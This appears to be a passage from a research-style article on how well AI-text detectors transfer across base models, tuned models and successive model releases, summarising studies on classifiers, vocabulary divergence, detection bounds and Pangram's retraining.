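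Tuning adds signs such as the noun-heavy grammar and favourite words that Reinhart and colleagues found in tuned models. Baidya and colleagues also built a classifier from more than 60 measurable features. The most useful features included the frequency of stock phrases such as "it is worth noting", the frequency of connecting words, and how much perplexity varied from sentence to sentence, which was more in human answers. This classifier matched the best encoders on new ChatGPT answers, with an AUROC of 0.9996, so a classifier does not need subtle signs to recognise a chatbot it was trained on.

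DivEye, the detector introduced in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025), also relies on evenness. It trains a classifier on nine statistics of token surprise, including the average, the variance and how abruptly surprise changes from one token to the next. In a comparison of 200 essays by GPT-4 Turbo with 200 by people, the machine essays had lower average surprise and much less variation in it.

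Basani and Chen argue that this happens because language models choose words to maximise likelihood. That description fits a tuned model or a low temperature better than a base model sampled at a temperature of 1, which draws words, including unlikely ones, in proportion to their probabilities. A classifier that learned to look for evenness in a chatbot's text could therefore miss base-model text, and one that learned a base model's sampling errors could miss text from a chatbot.

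### OpenAI's two classifiers

OpenAI built one of the first widely used classifiers in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages because of concerns about misuse. It fine-tuned RoBERTa to distinguish text by the largest GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, from web pages like those it was trained on. The classifier was about 95% accurate, which OpenAI said was not enough for use on its own. It recommended combining the classifier with human judgement and other evidence.

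In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a second classifier, trained on text from many models. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it labelled 26% of the machine texts and 9% of the human texts "likely AI-written". At those rates, if one text in ten were machine-written, about three quarters of the texts it flagged would be human-written. OpenAI also warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters. It withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy.

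The 95% and 26% figures measure different things, so the gap between them cannot be read as the effect of tuning. The 95% is accuracy on human and machine texts together, with all the machine texts coming from one model that the classifier had been trained to detect. The 26% is a true positive rate on a deliberately hard set of texts that OpenAI chose from many sources.

### The GPT-2 classifier on later models

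RAID, a public test collection that Dugan, Hwang and colleagues released in 2024, gives a better comparison. It contains more than six million machine-written texts by 11 models, including base and chat versions of two open models, Mistral and MPT. For each model, the researchers generated some texts with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and others by sampling at a temperature of 1. They generated half of the open models' texts with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

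The table shows the share of open models' texts that two trained classifiers detected at a threshold that flags 5% of human texts. The GPT-2 classifier is the smaller version of OpenAI's 2019 detector. The base models are Mistral, MPT and GPT-2, and the chat models are Mistral, MPT and Llama 2.

| Classifier and decoding | Base models | Base models, with penalty | Chat models | Chat models, with penalty |
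|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 classifier, greedy | 98.6% | 44.1% | 84.1% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 classifier, sampling | 60.5% | 35.4% | 77.9% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero, greedy | 74.7% | 34.6% | 98.8% | 93.7% |
| GPTZero, sampling | 9.4% | 4.8% | 98.4% | 82.5% |

With ordinary sampling and no repetition penalty, the GPT-2 classifier caught more of the chat models' text than of the base models' text, even though it had been trained on text from one of those base models. With greedy decoding, it did better on the base models. Greedy decoding makes base models repeat themselves often, and adding a repetition penalty cut detection by more than half, so much of what the classifier caught in that setting was probably repetition.

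The penalty lowered this classifier's detection of sampled chat text by 52 percentage points, compared with a largest gap of 17 points between base and chat models in the same setting. An operator can change such settings without retraining the model, so a sudden drop in detection does not prove that the model has changed.

A threshold that flags 5% of human texts is also lenient. When Rivera Soto and colleagues tested the classifier for older base models at stricter false-positive rates, it caught only 12% of chatbot samples, so the signs that survive tuning may be too weak to support an accusation.

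### Transfer from one generator to another

In *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), Pu, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on text from each of many models and tested it on text from all the others. No classifier worked on every model. However, classifiers trained on a medium-sized model often worked on the larger version of the same model, which suggests that versions of different sizes produce similar text when trained in similar ways.

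Baidya and colleagues tested transfer between tuned models from different companies. They took five encoders fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers and ran them on answers by five open chat models, with 200 answers per model for each of two question sets. For questions from the original collection, the RoBERTa classifier had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993 on the new models. Catching 95% of Llama 3.1's answers would have meant flagging 3% of human answers. Chat models from different companies evidently had much in common.

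The second set of questions was harder. On answers by the smallest Qwen 2.5 model in the test, RoBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.858, and a threshold that caught 95% of those answers would also have flagged 41% of human answers. A classifier based on DeBERTa, a newer encoder, had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.61 on the second set, whichever model wrote the answers.

Baidya and colleagues attribute these failures to a change of domain, from formal writing on several subjects to casual explanations. But 69% of the question pairs in the first collection came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, the same kind of source as the second collection. Differences in how the two collections were prepared may therefore matter as much as subject or tone.

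The researchers also tested whether the classifiers lost more accuracy on models whose text was less like ChatGPT's. They measured the distance between models' texts in three ways, using DeBERTa's internal representations. If anything, the classifiers lost more accuracy on the models closest to ChatGPT, although only one of the six correlations was statistically significant. With only five models, the result may depend heavily on the two from Qwen. Still, it suggests that general similarity between two models is a poor predictor of whether a detector trained on one will work on the other, because the detector may depend on a few features that the similarity measure hardly reflects.

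### Which features predict transfer

Xia and colleagues looked for those features. They collected 3,000 human texts from each of four sources: scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven tuned models then wrote counterparts to each text from six kinds of prompt. For every combination of model, source and prompt, the researchers fine-tuned a DeBERTa classifier and a multilingual RoBERTa classifier, making 168 of each.

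Classifiers were almost perfect on new text from the same combination of source, prompt and model they were trained on. Accuracy fell most when the source changed. For example, classifiers trained on abstracts were only 57% accurate on news. Changing the prompt usually had little effect, but including three human-written examples in it lowered accuracy to 80–89%. Classifiers trained on text from Qwen or Solar did poorly on text from Llama, while transfer among the other models was steadier.

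To explain the differences, Xia and colleagues measured 80 features of language. For each feature, they calculated the gap between human and machine text in the training data and subtracted the same gap in the test data. They then correlated this shift with the classifier's accuracy. The table gives the size of the correlation when only the model changed, for the three strongest features of each classifier.

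| Feature | DeBERTa classifiers | RoBERTa classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verbs | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Personal names | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Numerals | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| The pronoun "it" | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Active voice | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| The pronoun "yourself" | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The feature that best predicted accuracy differed between the two kinds of classifier, although both were trained on the same texts. Two detectors with equally good published results could therefore fail on different models. No feature explains much by itself, since a correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy.

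When all models and sources were combined, no feature's correlation with accuracy on new prompts exceeded 0.12, but some correlations were much stronger in particular cases. For Llama's product reviews, the number of short sentences had a correlation above 0.7 with accuracy on new prompts. For changes of source, use of the passive voice had a correlation of about 0.3 with accuracy, but no feature remained significant after correction for the number of features tested.

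How Xia and colleagues define a shift also limits what these correlations can show. Suppose Llama uses the past tense 2 percentage points less often than people do, and Qwen 5 points less often. The shift is −3 when a classifier moves from Llama to Qwen and +3 when it moves from Qwen to Llama. If accuracy fell to 60% in both directions, the two cases would cancel out and add nothing to the correlation. The correlations therefore mostly reflect which of two directions works better, and could miss a feature that harms transfer equally both ways. Correlating accuracy with the absolute size of the shift would test for such a feature more directly.

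All seven models were already tuned, so the study does not compare base models with their tuned versions. It does suggest a plausible reason why classifiers trained on base models fail on tuned ones. Tuning changes some of the same features, such as GPT-4o's low use of the passive, and a classifier that relies on one of these features could lose accuracy when that feature changes.

### The same model before and after tuning

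Anand and colleagues made the most direct comparison of base and tuned models. They used 100 openings from each of five kinds of writing: student essays, news, scientific abstracts, fiction and opinion pieces. Base models and their tuned versions continued the same openings with the same sampling settings, and the researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human continuation. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. In RAID, too, GPTZero caught nearly all sampled chat text and very little sampled base text.

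Anand and colleagues filtered out incoherent or repetitive base-model texts, which they describe as making the test conservative. If the detectors respond to such flaws, the filter would have made base text harder to detect and widened the gap. The result applies best to base-model text selected for quality.

The prompts also differed, with the base models receiving plain text to continue and the tuned models receiving a request in their usual chat format. When the researchers gave both versions of three models the same plain text, tuning still raised detection by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1, 31 for Qwen 2.5 and 90 for Gemma 2. Tuning therefore had a large effect of its own, but the prompt may account for much of the original gap for some models.

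A detection rate of 9% could mean that base-model text is too similar to human writing to detect, or that Pangram relies on the wrong signs. Results from classifiers trained on base-model text support the second explanation, at least in part. OpenAI's first classifier and the simple one that Reinhart and colleagues built both did much better than chance, and Basani and Chen report that DivEye was 97.3% accurate on the base version of Olmo 3. Base-model text therefore has detectable signs that a detector aimed at chatbots can miss. The companies behind Pangram and GPTZero have good reason to concentrate on chatbots, because few people write essays or articles with a base model.

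These results concern transfer from tuned models to base models. The GPT-2 classifier's 78% on sampled chat text in RAID suggests that transfer in the other direction is sometimes better. Tuned text may keep some of the base model's patterns while adding new ones. A classifier trained on base text could then recognize the old patterns in tuned text, while one trained on tuned text might rely almost entirely on the new ones, because they are more frequent and easier to learn.

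### What a test of preference tuning needs

Few studies have tested detectors at each separate stage of tuning.

Xu and Zubiaga's tests of Llama-7B come closest to measuring this transfer. GPTZero, a trained classifier, detected the model's text better after RLHF on one task and worse on the other, and chance might explain either change. The experiment isolates preference tuning, but the direction of its effect remains uncertain. GPTZero also had not been trained specifically on text from Llama's base model, so the test does not measure how well a classifier trained on a base model detects text from its tuned version.

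Basani and Chen also tested DivEye on tuned versions of Olmo 3. DivEye's accuracy was already high and rose to 100% on the DPO and reasoning versions, so tuning did not make the text harder for it to recognise. However, overall accuracy does not measure how many machine-written texts DivEye would catch at a strict false positive rate.

Anand and colleagues included versions of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 from three stages of tuning. For the separate stages, they report only how much detection changed when they experimentally altered the model's internal activity. Those figures cannot show whether DPO itself made the text easier or harder to detect.

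No published study appears to have trained a classifier on a base model's text and then tested it, at a fixed low false positive rate, on the same model's text after instruction training and again after preference tuning. The claim that preference tuning in particular defeats classifiers trained on base-model text is therefore plausible but untested. Ordinary preference tuning is also different from tuning aimed at lowering a detector's score, which Xu and Zubiaga note is possible.

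The missing experiment would take fairly little work, because the developers of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 have published a version from each training stage. Researchers could train one classifier per version, using the same prompts and human texts, and test every classifier on every version. If the classifier trained on the instruction-tuned version missed much of the text produced after DPO, but one trained on the post-DPO version detected it, preference tuning would have changed the signs of machine writing without removing them. Repeating the comparison with and without a repetition penalty, and at more than one temperature, would show whether tuning has a larger effect than settings any operator can change.

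## What happens to detection when a new model version is released

Vendors usually release only finished versions of a model, so anyone running a detector mainly needs to know whether it will work on the next one. In tests on successive versions, most releases barely reduced accuracy, but a few made a detector almost useless. New detectors trained on text from those few versions caught nearly all of it, which suggests that the old detectors failed to transfer to the new versions, rather than that the text had become too similar to human writing to detect.

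### An update that did little harm

Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *M4*. In March 2023 they collected ChatGPT's answers to questions from a Reddit forum, and in September they gave the updated ChatGPT the same questions with the same prompts. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on the March answers, and it identified 99.8% of the September ones. Of the texts it flagged, 99.0% were machine-written. If the test had equal numbers of human and machine answers, as the collection's test sets usually do, the false positive rate was about 1%. A detector trained on the September answers flagged no human text but identified only 92.0% of the March answers.

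Wang and colleagues conclude that a detector may remain effective on a newer version, which is reasonable for one product over six months. In the same collection, detectors did much worse on text from a different company's model, so they could also do worse on a new release that differs from its predecessor as much as one company's model differs from another's.

### One set of abstracts, 23 versions

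Nakajima and Mizuno tested many more releases, at a fixed false positive rate. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) between 2009 and 2018, 1,000 from each of four broad fields, and had 23 model versions rewrite them. The versions date from June 2023 to August 2026. Fourteen are from OpenAI, five are Alibaba's Qwen models, and four are from Meta.

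Each model version first reduced an abstract to a list of points, then expanded the list into a new abstract of at most 250 words. All versions received the same prompts and the same abstracts, so neither topic nor instructions can explain why a detector works on one version and fails on another. The researchers also converted typography such as curly quotation marks to plain characters in every text, so that a classifier could not separate published abstracts from chatbot output by punctuation alone.

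The researchers trained each detector, a RoBERTa classifier, on 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each abstract, then tested it on 791 other papers. They set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of a further 5,000 human abstracts, and repeated the procedure with ten random divisions of the papers.

They compared four ways of maintaining a detector:

- train it on the version it has to judge;
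- train it on that version and all the vendor's earlier ones;
- train it on the earlier versions only, which is the position of anyone screening text just after a release;
- train it once, on the vendor's oldest version in the study, and never update it.

### Two sudden failures

Detectors trained on the version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites, and at least 97.4% for every version. Including the vendor's earlier versions in the training data lowered the median only slightly, to 99.3%.

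Twenty of the versions had predecessors from the same vendor. Detectors trained only on those predecessors caught at least 85.5% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20, with a median of 95.4%. They caught 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Muse-Glimmer belongs to Meta's Muse series, while the three earlier Meta versions in the study belong to the older Llama series.

Detection did not decline steadily with each release. A detector whose training data included GPT-5's rewrites caught 85.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5.1, the next version. Even without updates, a detector can stay accurate for a long time if the models' writing doesn't change abruptly. The one trained on Qwen2.5, from September 2024, caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out nearly two years later. But the one trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards.

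The researchers tried two simpler prompts on 500 of the abstracts to check whether the two failures depended on their original prompt. The table compares detectors trained on the version itself with detectors trained on the vendor's earlier versions.

| Prompt | GPT-5, own detector | GPT-5, earlier versions | Muse-Glimmer, own detector | Muse-Glimmer, earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage rewrite, full set | 100.0% | 26.6% | 97.4% | 3.8% |
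| Two-stage rewrite, 500 abstracts | 99.0% | 10.2% | 84.6% | 2.6% |
| "Rewrite in an academic language" | 93.7% | 5.8% | 77.1% | 15.3% |
| "Improve the clarity and coherence" | 95.1% | 7.9% | 75.3% | 7.1% |

Both failures appear in every row. With the two-stage prompt, GPT-5's failure was milder, and the strict threshold caused part of it. With a looser threshold that allowed 5% false positives on the full set, the detector trained on earlier versions caught 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites but still only 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's.

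### Detectors that miss older versions

Detectors trained on a new version can also miss text from old ones. Those trained on the three latest OpenAI versions, all called GPT-5.6, caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. In 47 of 104 pairs of versions from the same vendor with different release dates, the detector trained on the earlier version caught fewer than half of the later version's rewrites. In 41 pairs, the detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites.

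In Nakajima and Mizuno's series of model versions, detectors trained on older versions and tested on newer ones failed almost as often as detectors trained and tested the other way round. This is hard to explain if new versions differ from old ones only in being closer to human writing, because a detector trained to recognise the small difference in a newer version should easily catch a larger difference of the same kind in an older one. David's earlier results, from a shorter series of OpenAI models, partly fitted that idea, since classifiers trained on newer models mostly worked better on older ones than the reverse.

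Detectors transferred better between models from the same period than between models from the same company, so a vendor's name is a poor guide to which detector will work. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from the same month. A detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, although OpenAI made both models.

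Two people also read rewrites of 40 papers by GPT-5 and by Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, without knowing which model had written which. They noticed that GPT-5 used more hyphens than the original author in 30 of the 40 papers, while Llama 4 did in five. Llama 4 used "we" less often than the author in 28 papers, and GPT-5 did in seven. A detector that relies on infrequent use of "we" would do well on Llama 4 and poorly on GPT-5, even though GPT-5 has other habits, such as adding hyphens.

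### How far apart two vocabularies are

To see whether word choice could explain the pattern, Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each pair of versions used each word. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

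$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that appears in the tuning objective, here with logarithms to base 2. The JSD is 0 if both versions use each word with the same frequency and 1 if they have no words in common. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it stays the same when the two versions are swapped.

In the earlier worked example, the first release gives "shows", "suggests" and "highlights" probabilities of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, and the second gives them 0.03, 0.89 and 0.08. The averages are about 0.03, 0.53 and 0.44. The first release's divergence from the average is 0.42 and the second's is 0.47, so the JSD, which is the mean of the two, is about 0.45. "Shows" contributes almost nothing because both releases rarely use it. A JSD of 0.45 over whole texts would be extreme, because real versions share most of their vocabulary, including all the common function words.

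For each of the 253 pairs of versions, the researchers compared the difference in vocabulary, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), with the average true positive rate of two detectors, each trained on one version and tested on the other. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean that a larger difference in vocabulary always went with worse transfer. It was −0.92 for pairs from the same vendor and −0.74 for pairs from different vendors. Controlling for the time between releases, the vendor and the length of the rewrites weakened the overall correlation only to −0.80. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions that older detectors missed, also differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

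Baidya and colleagues found that general similarity between models did not predict how well detectors transfer between them, but their measure may barely reflect word choice. Nakajima and Mizuno compared many more pairs, and every version rewrote the same abstracts, so differences in subject did not distort their word counts.

The correlation does not prove that vocabulary causes the failures, because grammar and punctuation probably change at the same releases. But the researchers showed that changes in word choice would be enough to cause them, using a second detector that looks only at the words in each sentence and ignores their order. This detector caught a median of 92.9% of rewrites when it was trained on the version being tested, but only 4.4% of GPT-5's and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's when it was trained only on earlier versions.

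### Why these failures are not convergence

The JSD compares machine versions with one another, so it doesn't measure how close any of them is to human writing. The total variation distance between human and machine text, $\mathrm{TV}$, measures this. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same text.

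The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the gap between its true and false positive rates cannot exceed the distance. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, write this as

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le \min(\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{TV},\,1),$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Averaging the right-hand side over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 limits the AUROC of any detector:

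$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le \frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

If the distance were 0.1, no detector could have an AUROC above 0.595. Chakraborty and colleagues credit this bound to Sadasivan and colleagues, who had used it to argue that detection becomes impossible as machine text approaches human text.

The same inequality also means that any detector's results set a minimum for the distance. If a detector catches 99.9% of rewrites at a 1% false positive rate, the distance is at least 0.989. The weakest of the version-specific detectors, the one for Muse-Glimmer, caught 97.4%, which implies a distance of at least 0.964. For this kind of text, then, none of the 23 versions had come close to matching human writing.

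A detector's failure, by contrast, doesn't set a maximum for the distance between a model's writing and human writing. The detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, which shows only that the distance is at least 0.028. A model that wrote exactly like a person apart from one rare habit could meet that minimum, but Muse-Glimmer's distance is at least 0.964.

In the three-phrasing example, the distance from human writing is 0.60 for the first release and 0.59 for the second, the same as the gap the best single-word detector achieved on each.

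Even a small distance per word can be enough for detection in a longer text. In the same example, the model tuned towards typical text has a distance of only 0.16 from human writing for one choice of phrasing, which would limit the AUROC to about 0.65. Over 100 independent choices, the distance rises to about 0.9. Chakraborty and colleagues prove more generally that if the two distributions differ at all, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows roughly with $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, where TV is the distance for one sample. They have in mind cases such as a social media account with many posts. The theorem is less useful to an editor with one abstract, because the editor cannot collect more samples and the words within a text are not independent.

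The distance also depends on how people use the model. With the prompt that asked only for better clarity and coherence, the median for version-specific detectors was 75.9%, and the lowest was 36.6%. These detectors had far fewer training examples than in the main test, but detectors trained on equally few examples from the two-stage prompt still reached a median of 97.3%. Light editing probably leaves much of the author's wording in place, which would make the result harder to tell from unedited text. This convergence comes from the human sentences that remain, not from a new model version.

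### Other families, including Claude

Nakajima and Mizuno excluded Anthropic's Claude models because the company restricts how customers may use output from its interface. An earlier comparison, *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), includes some of them. It tested 14 detectors on 29 versions from seven model families, all released before 2025, using 150 human and 150 machine texts per version for each of five kinds of writing. The table shows average AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT and for RADAR, a classifier trained against a program that paraphrased machine text to evade it.

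| Earlier and later version | Fast-DetectGPT, earlier | Fast-DetectGPT, later | RADAR, earlier | RADAR, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 and April 2024 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, May and November 2024 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet, February and October 2024 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku, March and October 2024 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
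| Qwen 7B, versions 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Llama 70B, versions 3.1 and 3.3 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Here too, most changes are modest and one is large. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, Fast-DetectGPT dropped 26 points and RADAR only two, so a change that is large for one detector may be small for another. All 14 detectors did worse on the newer Haiku, but ten of them did better on average on the newer Qwen versions. Yu and colleagues say that more advanced models in a family are harder to detect, but the Qwen results are an exception.

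On paraphrased social media posts, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC for the newer Haiku was 0.39, about three standard errors below 0.5. Convergence with human writing would bring the AUROC towards 0.5 but no lower, so this result suggests that the detector tended to score the new Haiku's text as less machine-like than human text, as with the release that favours "highlights" in the worked example. However, this is the most extreme of many results, so chance may have exaggerated it.

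In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) reran several detectors on four of these families. Binoculars was fairly stable. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.03 between versions of GPT-4o, 0.06 between versions of Claude Sonnet and 0.08 between versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. But the AUROC of OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier changed by as much as 0.55 between versions of Gemini.

These figures may look more reassuring than they are, because a detector with a high AUROC can still have a very low true positive rate at a strict threshold. The collection is also too small to measure that rate for each kind of writing, since 1% of 150 human texts is one or two documents.

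Yu and colleagues recommend including text from the first version of each model family in a detector's training data, so that it needs retraining less often. Adding text from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 raised one classifier's AUROC on the November version from 0.81 to 0.86. For GPT-4o, the same step raised AUROC by only about 0.01. The PNAS detector trained on GPT-4 shows that the advice also depends on later versions not changing abruptly.

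### Four public detectors on the same abstracts

Nakajima and Mizuno also ran four public detectors without training them on any abstracts, again at a 1% false positive rate. The table shows the results for some of the versions.

| Version | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR | OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.1% | under 0.1% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 9.4% | 8.5% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
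| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 3.7% | 0.0% | under 0.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.3% | 20.2% | 17.0% | 1.7% |
| Muse-Glimmer | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 26.5% | 19.8% | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.8 | 3.4% | 7.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Median of all 23 versions | 2.5% | 4.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The best result for any version was 30.3%. The strict threshold only partly explains the low results, because the median AUROCs were also low, from 0.55 for OpenAI's classifier to 0.67 for Binoculars. Model age doesn't explain the results well either, because the two likelihood detectors missed almost all the text written by GPT-4, the oldest version, and did better on GPT-4o.

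Rewritten text is also hard for such detectors to catch, as Perrone and Romano found with Fast-DetectGPT, so the figures are weak evidence of how these detectors perform on text that a model writes from scratch. They do show that a public detector can fail on text that is still detectable, since classifiers trained on the same abstracts caught nearly all of these rewrites.

### Covering every version at once

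An institution that had text from all 23 versions could run all 23 specialised detectors and flag an abstract if any of them did. This caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites and a higher share of every other version's, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Each detector wrongly flags 1% of human abstracts, so if their errors were independent, at least one detector would flag $1-0.99^{23}$, or 21%, of them. The actual figure is lower because several detectors often flag the same abstract.

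The researchers then set a single threshold for the whole combination, which reduced the false positive rate to 1.1%. The median true positive rate was still 99.3%, but the rate for Muse-Glimmer fell to 83.6%.

A single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 versions flagged 0.8% of human abstracts and missed a median of 2.8% of rewrites. It missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, although its training data included some of them. Only about one in 23 of its training examples came from Muse-Glimmer, because the researchers gave every detector one rewrite per paper to keep the comparison fair. When they used every available rewrite, the average miss rate was still 37.9%, ranging from 10.7% to 74.7% depending on how the papers were divided.

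Training on text from other vendors sometimes helped a detector catch a new release. A detector trained on all 22 earlier versions, from all three vendors, caught 42.5% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, compared with 3.8% for one trained only on Meta's. Muse-Glimmer's writing evidently shared some features with that of recent models by OpenAI or Alibaba. For GPT-5, a detector trained on the 11 earlier versions from all vendors caught 26.7% of rewrites, almost the same as one trained only on OpenAI's earlier versions.

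### A commercial detector

Institutions are more likely to buy a detector than to train one. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram, the product used to screen the conference track mentioned at the start, on 5,000 human abstracts and 400 rewrites by each model version. They used Pangram 3.3.2, the default in September 2026. It labelled one of the human abstracts as machine-written, a false positive rate of 0.02%. However, the abstracts had been online for years and Pangram could have been trained on some of them, so the rate for new human writing may be higher.

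The share of rewrites that Pangram labelled fully human-written ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier versions had failed on GPT-5. Pangram probably did better because GPT-5 had been available for a year, which gave the company time to train on its output. Muse-Glimmer dates from August 2026. *Hitting a Moving Target*, a June 2026 paper, already includes results for Pangram 3.3.2, so that version of Pangram probably predates Muse-Glimmer.

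Miss rates had no significant relation to release date across the 23 versions, so recency does not explain all the misses. Miss rates also varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, although only 40 of the 400 papers were in the health sciences. Pangram's miss rates are not directly comparable with those of the researchers' own detectors, which ran at a much higher false positive rate. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September, so the figures describe a product that customers no longer use.

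### What these tests cannot separate

All the results on the 23 versions come from edited English abstracts in one journal. The human text used for comparison dates from 2009–2018, but people's writing changes too. *Hitting a Moving Target* reports that as it changes, trained classifiers increasingly label human text as machine-written. In its analysis of recent writing, such classifiers estimated a rise in the use of language models more than three times as large as the rise estimated by a method that adapts to new text. A threshold that flags 1% of abstracts from 2018 may therefore flag more than 1% of those that people write in 2026, regardless of how the models change.

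The tests also cannot show which part of training caused a failure. Muse-Glimmer belongs to a different series from Meta's earlier versions and came out 16 months after the last of them, so its base model, example answers and preference tuning may all have changed. GPT-5 is the first OpenAI version in the study that reasons before it answers. It also ran under the vendor's default settings with a higher limit on output length. The temperature was 1.0 before and after the change, which rules out a temperature difference as the cause, but the effect of reasoning cannot be separated from the effects of everything else that OpenAI changed.

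A new architecture is evidently not enough to make a detector fail. Detectors trained on earlier versions caught 94.7% of the rewrites by Qwen3, which had a new architecture, and 99.2% of those by Llama 4, the first Meta model in the study to use only part of its network for each token. The training data and the later stages of training, including preference tuning, remain plausible causes of lost accuracy, but comparing finished releases cannot distinguish between them.

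## Ways of keeping a detector accurate

When a new model version appears, a detector's developer can generate text with it and retrain the detector on that text. This worked for nearly every version in Nakajima and Mizuno's study. Other researchers have tried to avoid retraining for each release, either by looking for signs that tuned models share or by letting the detector learn from the unlabelled texts it has to judge.

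### How Pangram trains its detector

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, mostly reviews, books and scientific papers. For each document selected for training, a language model writes a counterpart, which Pangram calls a synthetic mirror. For a restaurant review, the model receives the restaurant's name, the star rating and the length, and writes its own review. For an essay, it suggests a title and then writes a new essay to fit that title. As in the academic studies, the pairs match in topic and length, and Pangram deletes openings that reveal a model wrote the text.

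Adding more pairs helped only up to a point. Performance levelled off at about 40,000 examples for each kind of writing, and even a million examples in total did not raise accuracy above 98%. Most texts were so easy to classify that the network learned almost nothing from them. Emi and Spero therefore search for difficult ones:

1. Train a classifier on a random sample of human texts and their mirrors.
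2. Run it on the whole pool of human documents.
3. Sample the documents that it wrongly labels as machine-written, and generate a mirror of each.
4. Add these documents and mirrors to the training data, retrain, and repeat until the classifier stops improving.

This reduced the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on separate human documents and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles. Emi and Spero report the rate for email, which they had left out of the training data, as 0.8% in one place and zero in another.

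The search needs a very large pool of documents because hard examples become rarer as the classifier improves. After the company set aside 4 million documents for testing, 24 million remained. A classifier with a 2.29% false positive rate would mislabel about 550,000 of them, but one with a 0.02% rate would mislabel only about 4,800. At the lower rate, a developer with 100,000 documents would find about 20 hard examples.

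The search covers only human documents, so it reduces false accusations but cannot show which future models' text the classifier will miss. In early tests at a 1% false positive rate, Pangram caught at least 99.6% of text from each of seven open models absent from its training data. Emi and Spero predicted that Pangram would be the only detector to keep its performance as models became more capable.

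### Retraining after a release

That prediction failed in March 2026, at least for one kind of text. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, Ren, Raghavan and Garg tested Pangram on scientific abstracts that the new model had rewritten, and reported the results in *Hitting a Moving Target*. Pangram labelled only 34.0% of the abstracts as machine-written or machine-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Pangram's developer had reported that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in text length, prompts or subject matter may explain the gap.

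Pangram later told customers that it had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It released version 3.3 in May to correct this, and a bug fix, version 3.3.2, on 18 May, according to Pangram's model card (2026). Ren and colleagues found that detection of abstracts written by GPT-5.4 improved considerably after the repair, which had taken about ten weeks.

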